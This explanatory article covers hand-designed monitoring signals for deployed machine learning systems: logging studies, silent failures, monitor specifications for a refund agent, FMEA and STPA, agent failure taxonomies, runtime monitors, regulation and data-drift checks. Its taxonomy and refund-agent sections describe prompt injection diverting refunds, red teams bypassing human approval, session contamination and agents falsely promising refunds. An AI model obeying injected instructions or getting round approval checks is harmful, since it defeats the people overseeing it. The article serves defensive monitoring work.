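# Hand-designed monitoring signals for known failure modes in deployed machine learning systems

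## Software logs and the problem of silent model failure

Hand-designed monitoring signals are measurements that developers build into a machine learning system before release, each to reveal one kind of failure while the system is in use. A machine learning system is software whose behaviour comes largely from a model, which is a mathematical function. Training fits the model's numerical settings, called weights, to example data. Such systems score loan applications, read medical scans, answer customers' questions and, as agents, operate other software. Developers usually know some of the ways their systems will fail. For example, a chatbot will sometimes cite sources that do not exist, and a fraud detector will get worse as fraudsters change their habits. A developer can write a check that runs alongside the model and warns somebody when such a failure seems to have occurred. These signals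 are called "hand-designed" because people chose and defined the failure in advance, even if the detector is itself a trained model.

Programmers have long done something similar by writing log messages for the errors they foresee. The effectiveness of this practice in ordinary software is fairly well documented, but machine learning lacks one of the conditions it depends on.

### Logs, metrics, assertions and alerts

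A log message is a line of text that a program writes to a file when it reaches a certain point in its code. A program that cannot find its settings might write "ERROR: cannot open settings.conf, no such file". Programmers also give each message a level, from "debug" up to "fatal", so that a system in normal use can keep the serious messages and discard the rest. *Characterizing Logging Practices in Open-Source Software* (Yuan, Park and Zhou) found one line of logging code for every 30 lines of code across four large server programs.

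A metric is a number that software collects over time, such as the share of website requests that failed in the past ten minutes. An assertion is a written condition on inputs or outputs, such as a rule that a discounted price must not fall below zero, and a violation suggests an error. An alert is a notification that a person needs to do something, typically because a metric has crossed a limit. The simplest rule in Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter from one of the company's books on running large services, sends an alert when at least 0.1% of requests have failed over ten minutes.

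Google's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a companion book, reserves alerts for situations in which a human must act immediately, and tickets for those that can wait a few days. It describes logs as a record for diagnosis that nobody is expected to read "unless something else prompts them to do so". The same measurement can trigger an alert or just be logged, but a system that only logs it depends on someone noticing the problem by other means.

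In reliability engineering, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, separates a fault (a bug, a broken part, a wrong setting) from the error it produces inside the system and from the failure that follows if the error reaches the user. Many errors never reach the user. A failure mode is a nameable way in which a system goes wrong, such as answering too late or inventing a citation. A signal is a value, recorded by software while the system runs, that developers intend to indicate one named failure mode. A monitor is the code or model that computes the signal and compares it with a threshold. For invented citations, the signal might be the number of references in an answer that are missing from a library catalogue, and the monitor would be the program that looks up each reference, counts the missing ones and raises an alert if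 the count is above zero.

A monitor can itself fail by missing a real failure or by raising a false alarm, the two failure modes that Avižienis and colleagues give for detecting mechanisms. The standard measures of these errors are recall, the share of real failures that a monitor flags, and precision, the share of its alerts that are real failures. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 40 of them with an invented citation, and the monitor flags 50 answers, 30 of which do have an invented citation. Its recall is 30/40, or 75%, and its precision is 30/50, or 60%. Precision is usually easier to estimate, because someone can go through the 50 flagged answers by hand, while finding the ten misses means searching the other 950.

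### What 250 failures left in the logs

Logging works only if programmers guess correctly which errors will matter. Yuan, Park and colleagues (2012), in *Be Conservative*, checked how good those guesses were. They randomly sampled 250 failures that users had reported and developers had fixed in five widely used systems: the Apache web server, the squid web proxy, the PostgreSQL database, the version-control system SVN and the GNU Coreutils, a set of command-line tools. Four inspectors spent four months tracing the failures from their root causes to the symptoms users saw.

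In 154 of the failures, the program detected an error before it failed, for example when a call to the operating system returned an error code. A similar routine check would have caught an error in another 39. Together these cases make up 77% of the sample, and they fall into a few specific patterns that recur across programs.

For 142 of the 250 failures (57%), the logs contained no relevant message. In their introduction, Yuan and colleagues describe all 142 as failures whose detectable errors went unlogged, but their breakdown supports this for only 85, about a third of the full sample. In 46 of those 85, the program detected the error but logged nothing, and in the other 39, a generic check would have found it. The remaining 57 failures offered no obvious place for a log message.

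One of these missed opportunities was in Apache. A user's configuration pointed the server to an invalid file. The code detected that the file had not opened but terminated without logging anything. After many exchanges with the user, a developer added an error message, which made the cause clear. A Squid failure took longer to diagnose. The server kept running out of file descriptors, the handles a program needs for open files and connections. The developers went through 45 rounds of discussion with the user before they logged a failed connection to a name server, an error the code was already checking for.

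Across the sample, failures without a log message took on average 2.2 times as long to resolve as those with one, measured by the median time from the user's report to a correct patch. The ratio ranged from 1.4 to 3.0 depending on the system. The two groups may differ in other ways, and bugs that leave no message could be harder to resolve for other reasons. Yuan and colleagues concede this, though they knew of no evidence for it.

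Their breakdown by symptom matters more for machine learning. Programmers had logged the error in 102 of the 113 failures where the program detected an error and shut down. The other 137 failures appeared as crashes, hangs, wrong or incomplete results, or leaked resources, and only six of them had a log message. Even in conventional software, logging worked well mainly when the program detected an error and stopped.

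### Errlog and the case for foreseeing types

Yuan and colleagues then built Errlog, a tool that reads a program's source code and inserts the missing log messages. It searches for seven generic patterns, including unchecked error codes, failed input checks, abnormal exits, and cases the programmer forgot to list that fall through to a default branch. It also looks for conditions specific to one program. If the programmers logged a condition in more than two places, and more often than they left it unlogged, Errlog treats it as worth logging everywhere. Before inserting a message, it checks whether an existing one would already report the error. While the program runs, Errlog records only the first, second, fourth, eighth (and so on) occurrence in the same context, on the assumption that anything that happens constantly is probably not an error.

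In its standard mode, Errlog reproduced on average 84% of the log statements that programmers had written by hand in ten projects, and slowed the programs by 1.4%. A more cautious mode, limited to definite errors, reproduced 52%. Yuan and colleagues also tested Errlog on 238 of the 250 failures, since the rest would not compile on the test machines. The share with a relevant message rose from 41% to 75%, and to 79% in the most aggressive mode. This somewhat overstates the tool's performance, because Yuan and colleagues had taken its patterns from the same failures. The 84% figure is a fairer measure, because five of the ten projects were new. In performance tests with no known failures, 35 of 405 error checks still produced messages, in some cases because a program was deliberately confirming that a file did not exist.

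A trial with 20 programmers tested whether Errlog's messages helped them fix failures. Each programmer had up to 40 minutes to fix each of five real failures, and a random half of the group received the messages for each failure. Fixes took an average of 10.4 minutes with the messages and 25.7 minutes without them. The messages helped most when the symptom gave no clue to the cause. In the Apache case above, some programmers without the message never suspected the configuration and began debugging the code. The messages made no significant difference for a crash that programmers could reproduce at will and examine in a debugger. Most of the programmers were unfamiliar with the code, and the experimenters knew which version each of them had, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

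In machine learning, as in other software, people can foresee many types of failure even when they cannot foresee the particular bug. No Apache developer could have predicted that a particular user would point the server to a particular invalid file, but any of them could have predicted that some file would eventually fail to open, and one generic message would have covered every instance. Seven patterns covered most of the sample, and none required knowledge of a specific bug.

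Errlog still had no message for 21% of the failures, because their error conditions were subtle, specific to the program's domain, or never passed up by a lower layer of software. In the companion study of revision histories, Yuan and colleagues found that developers had revised 36% of log messages at least once as an afterthought, often because they had changed their minds about how serious an error was.

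### Why a model has no line to log

In the Apache example, the failure appeared at a specific line of code, where the operating system returned an error code and the programmer only had to log it. This was possible because someone had already defined what counts as failing to open a file.

A model has no line of code that runs only when it makes a mistake, so a programmer has nowhere to put an error message. The model turns the input into numbers, performs a long series of arithmetic operations on them and turns the result into a label or a sentence. The program runs in the same way whether the answer is right or wrong. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, contrast the explicit instructions that people write with the "inscrutable weights" that training produces. They add that the causes of a model's errors are hard to localise and that short patches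 to the code do not remove them.

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for a precedent and it returns the name, court and date of a case that never took place. The reply is grammatical and correctly formatted, and it arrives in the usual time. The server records a successful request. This is a silent failure: a wrong or harmful output that causes no software error, so that ordinary system monitoring shows nothing. (In the taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues the same phrase means almost the reverse, a system that delivers no output at all. Their term for a failure that no warning accompanies is "unsignaled".)

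Conventional software has silent failures too. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* notes that a web server can report success while delivering the wrong content, and that only end-to-end tests can detect this. Such a test works because the tester knows what the page should contain. Developers also test models on questions with known answers, but the results reveal little about whether the model correctly answered the question a user typed a minute ago. Nobody yet has the ground truth for that question, meaning the correct answer or actual outcome. It may arrive late, as when a borrower defaults two years after the model approved the loan, or never.

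The developer therefore has to find something observable that tends to accompany the error. The input may look unlike anything in the training data, a cited case may be missing from the court's database, two answers to the same question may contradict each other, or an agent may try to delete a file it had no reason to touch. But a real case can also be missing from a database, and a model can be wrong about ordinary inputs. An error code means by definition that an operation failed, whereas these signals have only a statistical relation to the mistake, which developers have to measure on examples where they know the answer. That relation can also weaken after release without any change to the code. Models have no equivalent of Errlog's seven patterns, which exist because nearly all programs report errors through the same few conventions, so each failure mode of a model needs its own signal.

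AI safety researchers have treated detecting such failures as a research problem in its own right. Hendrycks and colleagues made "Monitoring" one of the four problems in their research agenda, alongside robustness, alignment and how the surrounding institutions handle AI systems. This included warning operators of anomalies, getting models to express honest uncertainty, and finding functions that someone has hidden in a model. They called for detectors with high recall and few false alarms, since too many false alarms lead operators to stop paying attention. They also expected that safety methods for ordinary software would not work unchanged for machine learning.

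### Records, warnings and who notices first

Users had already reported all 250 failures in the sample. The messages that Errlog added shortened the search for a cause, but the study did not test whether they would have alerted anyone to a failure in progress. This is a modest limitation for conventional software, because a server crash is easy to notice. However, if a failure is silent and nobody complains, nobody opens the log. To learn of silent failures, a developer needs a log, a threshold that triggers a warning, and a person to receive it.

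Failure rates and log entries work best together. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) shows a monitor from Microsoft's cloud that raises a high-severity incident if more than 4% of a service's calls fail within an hour. In the example, the failure rate alerted an engineer to the problem. The alert also included a count of the logged errors behind it, among them six failed logins with expired keys, which showed the cause.

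That monitor counts failed calls, however, so it misses calls that return a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues studied incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024. Of the high-severity incidents they analysed in depth, 14.5% were what they call invalid inference, in which the model ran and the service returned a bad result without any error. Most of these were drops in response quality. In the rest, content filters let harmful text through or blocked harmless requests. Elsewhere in their data, faulty processors in worn-out hardware produced gibberish.

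People reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services, where monitors reported the rest. Of the incidents that monitors raised, 11.0% were false alarms in the generative AI services and 3.8% in the others. Silent failure explains only part of these differences. The incidents include plain outages, nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors had been adapted from ones written for other kinds of service. But Chen and colleagues note that users often found and reported invalid inference themselves.

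## Turning anticipated failures into written monitor specifications

Each failure mode of a model needs its own signal, so developers have to design the signals one at a time. Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to answer customers' messages, look up their orders and issue refunds. The managers worry that the agent will give money away. No program can check for that directly, because it could mean paying a refund twice, paying the wrong person or believing a false claim, and each of these leaves different evidence. For each one, the developers need a monitor specification, which states in writing what the failure is, what data would reveal it, what value counts as normal, and what someone will do when an alert arrives.

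### From a worry to a working signal

Developers begin by listing failure modes, each narrow enough that two people reading the same trace would agree on whether it had occurred. A trace is the ordered record of one run, including the calls an agent makes to other software. "The refunds on one order add up to more than the customer paid" is a better entry than "the agent refunds too much" because people can check it quickly instead of arguing over what counts as too much.

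The next step is to link the failure to something software can measure. The agent issues refunds by calling a payment tool, so the trace records the order number and amount of every refund, and the shop's accounts record the total paid for the order. The signal is the total refunded on the order minus the total paid.

The signal also needs a baseline. Here the baseline is zero, and anything above it is an error. For other failures the baseline has to come from data, such as the decisions of the staff who handled refunds before the agent did. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources and describes monitoring as beginning with these choices of expected behaviour, baseline and acceptable range. The review found that tools have largely automated data collection and problem detection, but people still do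 much of the configuration.

The developers then set a severity and name a responder. A bug that overpays one order may overpay hundreds within the hour, so they choose an immediate alert over a ticket. The alert goes to the payments engineer on call, who has permission to switch off the refund tool. The specification should state this permission, because an engineer who needs a manager's approval at night might not get it until morning. Naveed and colleagues likewise conclude that monitoring depends on clear responsibilities, escalation procedures and the organisation's ability to act, as well as on accurate detection.

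Finally, the developers inject the failure in a test copy of the system. They script a second refund on an order that the shop has already refunded in full, and check that the alert reaches the engineer's phone. They also replay a few thousand ordinary traces to count false alarms. Some of these might come from refunds of return postage, which was never part of the price. An injected failure reflects only what its author had in mind, so a monitor that passes may still miss real cases. Developers also tend to revise their definition of a failure after seeing real outputs, and then have to repeat the test.

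### Failure mode and effects analysis

Developers can draw up the initial list by brainstorming, but safety engineers have more systematic methods. The best known is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military set out as a procedure in 1949. A team takes each component or function of a system in turn and writes down how it could fail, what would cause the failure, what the effects would be and which existing checks would catch it. In the common scored version, the team also rates each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales and multiplies the ratings:

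risk priority number = severity × occurrence × difficulty of detection

Occurrence is how often the team expects the failure to happen, and a detection rating of 10 means no existing check would catch it. The team then works on the failures with the highest numbers.

A good monitor lowers the detection rating. If the shop's developers rate overpaid orders 6 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 8 for detection, the product is 144. A reliable monitor might cut the detection rating to 2 and the product to 36, even though the agent overpays as often as before. The detection rating can be equally high whether nobody has written the check yet or nobody knows how to write one.

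The multiplication has a more basic flaw because the ratings are ordinal. They rank failures but don't measure the distances between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose the team rates a diverted refund 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection, and a falsely promised refund 4, 5 and 3. The products are 54 and 60, so the false promise ranks first. If the occurrence scale had run from 2 to 11 instead of 1 to 10, the same judgements would have given 81 and 72, and the diverted refund would have ranked first. Multiplication also gives a rare catastrophe (10 × 1 × 5) the same score as a trivial failure that happens constantly (1 × 10 × 5).

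In 2019 the American and German car industry associations replaced the product of the ratings in their joint FMEA handbook with a table. The table assigns each combination of ratings a high, medium or low priority and gives severity the most weight. It seems the better choice for machine learning too, where the occurrence rating is especially unreliable. An engineer rating a pump can look up how often similar pumps have failed, but a new model has no such history before release.

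### Unsafe actions in place of broken parts

FMEA works best when a system has parts that fail in known ways. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method of hazard analysis that the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from the actions a system can take. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and go through each control action to find the circumstances in which it would be unsafe. An action can be unsafe because the controller:

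- omits it when the situation requires it
- takes it when it causes a hazard
- takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- stops it too soon or continues it too long.

Only then do the analysts look for causes.

For the shop, the main control action is issuing a refund. The agent might refuse a refund the shop owes, grant one the shop does not owe, or pay before the returned goods have arrived. If it can also arrange refunds in monthly instalments, it might let them continue after the debt is settled. Each of these failures pairs an action with a circumstance, so it is easy to turn into a condition on the trace. For example, "pays before the goods arrive" becomes a refund call on an order with no warehouse scan.

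STPA can also find failures in which every part works as designed. Suppose the warehouse software issues a refund for any parcel it scans, and the agent refunds a customer who has proof of postage. Both follow their instructions, and the customer gets two refunds. An FMEA that examined the agent and the warehouse software separately could easily miss this.

STPA also suits neural networks because the analysts do not need to know how the network goes wrong internally. However, they can only monitor circumstances that the shop can observe. "Grants a refund for goods that were not damaged" is a valid unsafe control action, but the shop has no record of what was in the parcel when the customer opened it.

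### Taxonomies and past incidents

A team can draw on published lists of failures instead of thinking of every one itself. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the company's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published a list of failure modes for traditional AI systems in 2019. In 2020 it worked with the research organisation MITRE and 11 others on a catalogue of attacks that has since become MITRE ATLAS.

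The 2025 list, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, covers 27 failure modes in agents, identified using FMEA. Bryan and colleagues interviewed outside developers, reviewed code and tried to make existing systems fail. Some modes, such as agent impersonation, are unique to agents. Others, such as invented facts, incorrect permissions and cross-domain prompt injection, also occur in simpler AI systems but matter more in agents. In cross-domain prompt injection, a model obeys hidden instructions in an email or web page it reads. Each entry describes the failure, its effects, where it is likely to occur and a sample scenario. Bryan and colleagues advise developers to design logging that detects these modes promptly, but the choice of signal depends on the system. They also warn that the list is incomplete and that some modes will not apply to a given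 system.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that a year of attacks on deployed agents confirmed some predictions from the 2025 list, falsified others and revealed failures that nobody had anticipated. It adds seven failure modes. One is session context contamination, in which an attacker plants information early in a conversation to bias the agent's later steps. No single step looks clearly abnormal, so a monitor has to analyse the whole session, and most of the systems that the team attacked had no such monitor. A developer who had written a per-message check for every entry on the 2025 list would probably have missed this failure.

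Some entries in the update lead directly to a signal. The failure that the red team exploited most consistently was bypassing human approval, sometimes by wearing reviewers down with repeated requests, so Microsoft recommends monitoring how often an agent asks for approval. The update also draws on incidents elsewhere. Soon after OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents, launched in January 2026, 336 malicious plugins turned up in its marketplace, including some that stole login details. The updated list includes an entry for compromised components and advises developers to fix the version of every external tool and watch for changes in its description. A monitor could compare a tool's current description with the one that a developer last approved.

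A company's own complaints and incident reports are narrower than a public taxonomy but fit its system better. The shop could start with a year of disputes over refunds handled by staff. The company would still need to estimate separately how much its list of failures omits.

### Five specifications for the refund agent

The table shows what the shop's developers might have written after this work.

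| Failure mode | Signal | Baseline and threshold | Severity | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds on one order exceed the price paid | Total refunded minus total paid | Zero; alert on any excess | High | Payments engineer switches off the refund tool |
| Hidden instructions in a customer's attachment divert a refund | Destination account differs from the one that paid | Same account; hold any refund that differs | High | Security engineer reviews the trace before releasing the money |
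| Agent promises a refund but never issues it | Reply announces a refund; trace has no successful refund call | No such replies; ticket for each one | Medium | Support lead issues the refund or corrects the reply the same day |
| Agent becomes more generous after a model update | Weekly share of refund requests that the agent approves | Staff approved 62% before release; ticket above 67% | Medium | Product owner reads 50 approved cases within two days |
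| Agent believes a false story about damaged goods | No good signal; number of claims per customer is a weak substitute | Typical number of claims for customers with similar spending | Medium | Fraud team reviews frequent claimants |

These signals vary considerably in quality. The check for overpaid orders compares two numbers from reliable records, so it should rarely be wrong once the developers have accounted for postage. The check on destination accounts is almost as simple, but it will block refunds to some honest customers, such as those whose cards have expired since they paid. It also detects a hidden instruction only if the instruction changes where the refund goes, so it would miss an attacker who asks for an undeserved refund to the original card.

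Detecting a false promise requires software that can interpret the meaning of the reply. If the agent has not called the payment tool, "Your refund is on its way" is a failure, unless the customer is asking about last week's refund. The developers would have to label several hundred replies by hand to measure the check's accuracy.

The approval rate covers many cases, so it cannot identify a wrong refund. If the agent handles 1,000 requests a week, chance alone gives the weekly approval rate a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, so a rise of 5 points is unlikely to be luck. The rise could still come from a faulty batch of kettles, so the response is to read 50 cases rather than switch the agent off.

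When a customer successfully lies, the trace can be identical to that of an honest claim. In both cases, the customer reports a broken kettle, and the agent checks the policy and pays. The shop never learns whether the story was true, and a human employee would have been fooled too. Counting each customer's claims catches people who lie repeatedly but misses anyone who lies once. The shop can reduce the loss by requiring photographs or the return of expensive goods, but these are changes to the process rather than monitoring signals. The false story still belongs in the table, because otherwise the managers might take a lack of alerts as evidence that customers are honest.

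### Why engineers find monitors hard to specify

Monitors are easier to specify for the shop, whose agent acts through a few well-defined tools, than for perception systems in cars. In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten practitioners about safety-critical machine learning, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They recruited from five companies, in areas from driver assistance to telecommunications networks, and included two academic researchers with industry experience. They sorted the answers into 17 challenges, most of which concern monitors.

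One problem was the lack of a failure model. In ordinary safety engineering, a failure model describes how a fault in one component spreads through the system until something goes wrong, and engineers place their checks along that path. To do this, they must divide the system into parts and work out how each one fails. Four interviewees said they could see only the network's inputs and outputs. After a mistake, one of them could not tell whether the car had misclassified an object, planned badly or carried out a good plan badly.

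Part of the obstacle was commercial, because the same interviewee's company bought its network from a supplier that would not disclose the details. Heyn and colleagues therefore recommend less restrictive intellectual property protection. That would help engineers separate perception errors from planning errors, but probably not trace a fault through the network's weights.

Five interviewees had trouble finding suitable conditions to check. Many networks output a confidence score with each answer, and a low score could trigger a warning, but the engineers did not know how the score related to correct behaviour. "We say confidence, that's really important. But what can actually go wrong here?" asked a manager responsible for functional safety. Heyn and colleagues recommend that developers measure how confidence relates to actual performance before they build a monitor on it.

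The interviewees also described drawbacks of monitors. A car's computer has little spare capacity, and a slow monitor can delay the functions it is supposed to protect. A monitor that can overrule the network will also reject some correct detections. Another interviewee objected to the habit of relying on the monitor alone for safety, arguing that safety should come from the monitor and the model together.

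This is a small study, and contacts at the companies suggested whom to interview. Five of the eight quotations on monitors come from one person, who worked on automated driving. But other work supports the central complaint. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from firms including Airbus, Renault and Thales, lists the difficulty of specifying what a learned component should do among seven main obstacles to certification.

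### Specifying from the hazard

Designers can write conditions for the system around a network without modeling how the network itself fails. Safety engineers already do this with other components. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) explains that traditional safety monitors check properties that experts have derived from an analysis of the whole system. These monitors can treat a network as a black box if another source of information, such as a second sensor, provides the state of the surroundings.

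Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, turned this approach into a procedure called FAME. Engineers derive candidate conditions from a hazard analysis, with explicit limits on time and magnitude. They then try to break the conditions in simulation with sensor faults, fog and glare, and adjust the limits according to what they find. To avoid ambiguity, they fill in sentence templates such as "If C holds, then within Δt, R must hold". Each template corresponds to a formula in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measurements may change over time, and software turns the formula into a monitor. For example:

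G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) ⇒ F<sub>[0, 0.1]</sub>(conf > 0.8))

G means "always", ∧ means "and", and F<sub>[0, 0.1]</sub> means "at some point in the next 0.1 seconds". Whenever the network reports a pedestrian less than 30 metres away, its confidence must exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds.

Yang and Wang tested a related condition on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. For anything it classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead, the detector had to report a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames. In 100 drives with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector silently failed in 31, and the monitor caught 29 of these. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary drives, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the detector's processing time, which suggests that such monitoring can require little computing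 power.

The detection rate of 29 out of 31 is less impressive than it looks, because Yang and Wang counted failures using the same condition that the monitor checked. In both misses, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The monitor missed these errors because its condition applied only to objects already classified as pedestrians. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose a new rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled "statue". This rule can be checked in simulation, where the true identity of each object is available, but a monitor in a car on the road would need other evidence, such as a radar reading of a "statue" that moves at walking pace.

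FAME therefore makes it easier to write a condition precisely, and stress tests can expose a missing one. However, FAME does not establish what a confidence of 0.8 means on a real road. Evidence from live use is generally rare. Naveed and colleagues found that, of 78 sources presenting a monitoring approach or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and nine had evaluated monitoring in live production.

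### Event lists in law

Regulators also write lists, mainly of events that a system must record. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car on suitable roads until they ask the driver to resume. According to the United Nations treaty register, the regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties. The car must record events including the system's activation and deactivation, its demands that the driver take over, emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and severe failures.

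Such a list must be as precise as any other monitor specification. Documents collected by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, show that regulators had to amend the entry for an aborted lane change. The original entry referred to the lane change "procedure", which begins when the car signals. The amendment, adopted in March 2023, refers to the "manoeuvre", in which the car crosses the line.

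The recorder is mainly meant to let authorities evaluate safety and establish whether the system or the driver was in control. It does this well, because the car's software either causes the listed events or can sense them. But the recorder can miss silent failures. If the system overlooks a cyclist and passes too close without braking or hitting anything, it may trigger none of these events.

In June 2026 a UN forum approved rules for fully driverless systems that require a data recorder and require manufacturers to monitor performance continuously and report it. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules were expected to take effect about a month later. An amendment to the draft, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, required storing images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. Investigators could use these images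 to find a cyclist that the software had missed, if something had triggered the recording.

The EU's AI Act mostly leaves providers to decide which events to log. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to monitoring by the organisation that uses the system. A hiring tool and a medical device would need very different logs to meet these aims.

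The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. These systems must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. An investigator could use this record to examine a false match. But the minimum requirements don't include keeping the image when the system fails to recognise someone who is in the database, so the log helps to estimate precision but not recall.

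None of these duties apply yet. In 2026, the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. By 2 September 2027, the European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring after sale, with a template for the plan each provider must write.

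## Checks on the data a model receives

The easiest signals to write are checks on a model's inputs. A lender may wait two years to learn whether its model was right to approve a loan, but a program can tell immediately that an applicant's age of 430 is a mistake. Input checks need no ground truth, and they can stop a bad record before the model scores it. However, they don't measure the model's answers, so they are useful only to the extent that strange inputs and wrong answers occur together.

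### Written constraints

Suppose the lender's model estimates the chance that an applicant will repay. It works from a list of features, the usual name for the individual facts that a model receives. The developers might write these constraints:

- monthly income is a number (type)
- age is between 18 and 100 (range)
- no more than 2% of a day's applications lack an income (missing values)
- the credit report is less than 30 days old (freshness)
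- employment status is "salaried", "self-employed" or "retired" (permitted categories).

Without such checks, bad data can make a model fail silently. If a broken web form leaves a loan applicant's income blank, other software may fill in 0 or −1 before the data reaches the model. The model then scores the applicant as someone with no income, and the lender refuses the loan.

Constraints miss values that are wrong but plausible. Say a new version of the form asks for annual instead of monthly income, and an applicant who earns 3,000 a month enters 36,000. A monthly limit of 100,000 would let this through. A limit of 20,000 would catch it, but would also flag the few applicants who really earn more than that.

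### TensorFlow Data Validation

Writing constraints by hand is slow when a model has thousands of features. TensorFlow Data Validation, a free tool from Google, produces a first draft of the constraints automatically. It computes statistics for each feature in a sample of training data, such as its type, how often it is missing and which categories occur. From these it infers a schema, a file that lists the properties the data should have.

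A developer then edits the schema, because the sample may be unrepresentative. For example, the inferred list of employment categories will lack parental leave if nobody in the sample was on it, and the schema may require an income in every record if that field was never blank. The tool computes the same statistics for each new batch of data, compares them with the schema and reports any mismatch as an anomaly, which can trigger an alert.

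According to TensorFlow (2018), developers should respond to an alert by fixing the data, or by updating the schema if the change is legitimate, such as a new valid category. Updating the schema stops the alerts but does not retrain the model. If the lender adds "on parental leave" to the schema, the model still has no training examples of such applicants.

In *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) report that hundreds of product teams at Google used their data validation system to check several petabytes of data a day. They credit it with catching errors earlier, improving models and saving time on debugging. These are the developers' own claims, but a 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues cites the system as an example of mature support for checking data at scale.

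### Training-serving skew

Schema checks miss some faults because every record is still valid. Developers often train a model on features computed from stored records, then use separate code to compute the same features in live use. If the training code averages an applicant's bank balance over 90 days and the live code averages it over 30, both averages satisfy the schema, but the model receives a different quantity from the one it was trained on.

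This is training-serving skew, a difference between the data that developers train a model on and the data it receives in use. Developers can test for it by running the same applications through both pieces of code and comparing the results feature by feature. Where that is impractical, they can compare the two sets of data as a whole. This kind of skew is present from release, whereas drift develops later, but the same statistical measures work for both.

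### The population stability index

One such measure, common in credit scoring, is the population stability index (PSI). It compares the share of records in each category:

PSI = Σ (a<sub>i</sub> − e<sub>i</sub>) × ln(a<sub>i</sub> / e<sub>i</sub>)

Here e<sub>i</sub> is the share of the training data in category i, and a<sub>i</sub> is the share of the current data. Suppose the lender now has fewer salaried applicants and more retired ones than it had in training:

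| Employment status | Training share | Current share | Difference | ln(current / training) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.405 | 0.081 |
| Self-employed | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.154 | 0.008 |
| Retired | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.916 | 0.137 |

The products add up to 0.226, which would raise an alert at a common threshold of 0.2. The index is zero when the two distributions are identical, and no category can reduce the total, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. Retired applicants contribute most, even though the salaried share moved further, because the logarithm reflects relative change. TensorFlow Data Validation uses a simpler measure for categories, the largest change in any one share, which is 0.20 here.

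For a numerical feature such as income, the software first sorts the values into bins, often ten of them. In a small batch, the share of records in each bin can differ noticeably from the training data by chance, which raises the index. If the training set is large and there is no drift, the index averages roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the number of records in the batch. With ten bins and 50 records, that average is 9/50, or 0.18, which is almost at the threshold.

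In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) measured the effect on a census dataset with 14 features. He simulated 30 days of monitoring and drew each day's batch from the reference data itself, so every alarm was false. With 50 records a day, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 records, it raised an alarm on about 12 days, and with 300 it raised none. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days at every batch size. When Singh gradually raised people's ages by up to 20 years, the test detected the change on as many as 90% of the affected days.

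### Harmless shifts and concept drift

An index of 0.226 does not show whether the lender has a problem, because it would be the same whether or not the model's error rate had risen. The change may have come from an advertising campaign aimed at pensioners. If the model misjudges 4% of applicants in every group, its error rate stays at 4% whatever the mix, and the alert is a nuisance. But if the model misjudges 12% of retired applicants and 4% of the rest, because it saw few retired applicants in training, its overall error rate rises from 4.8% to 6%.

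The lender can also have a serious problem when the index is zero. For example, 300 of its 1,000 new borrowers each month might be self-employed, with 5% of them defaulting. If a new tax on small businesses raises that rate to 15%, but applicants report the same incomes and jobs as before, no input check will raise an alarm. The model will still predict 15 defaults among each month's self-employed borrowers, when 45 will default.

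This is concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. In the lender's case, the distribution of correct answers for a given input, P(Y|X), changed, but the distribution of the inputs, P(X), did not. Checks on the inputs alone cannot detect drift that leaves P(X) unchanged, so the lender needs outcomes, or an early substitute such as missed first payments.

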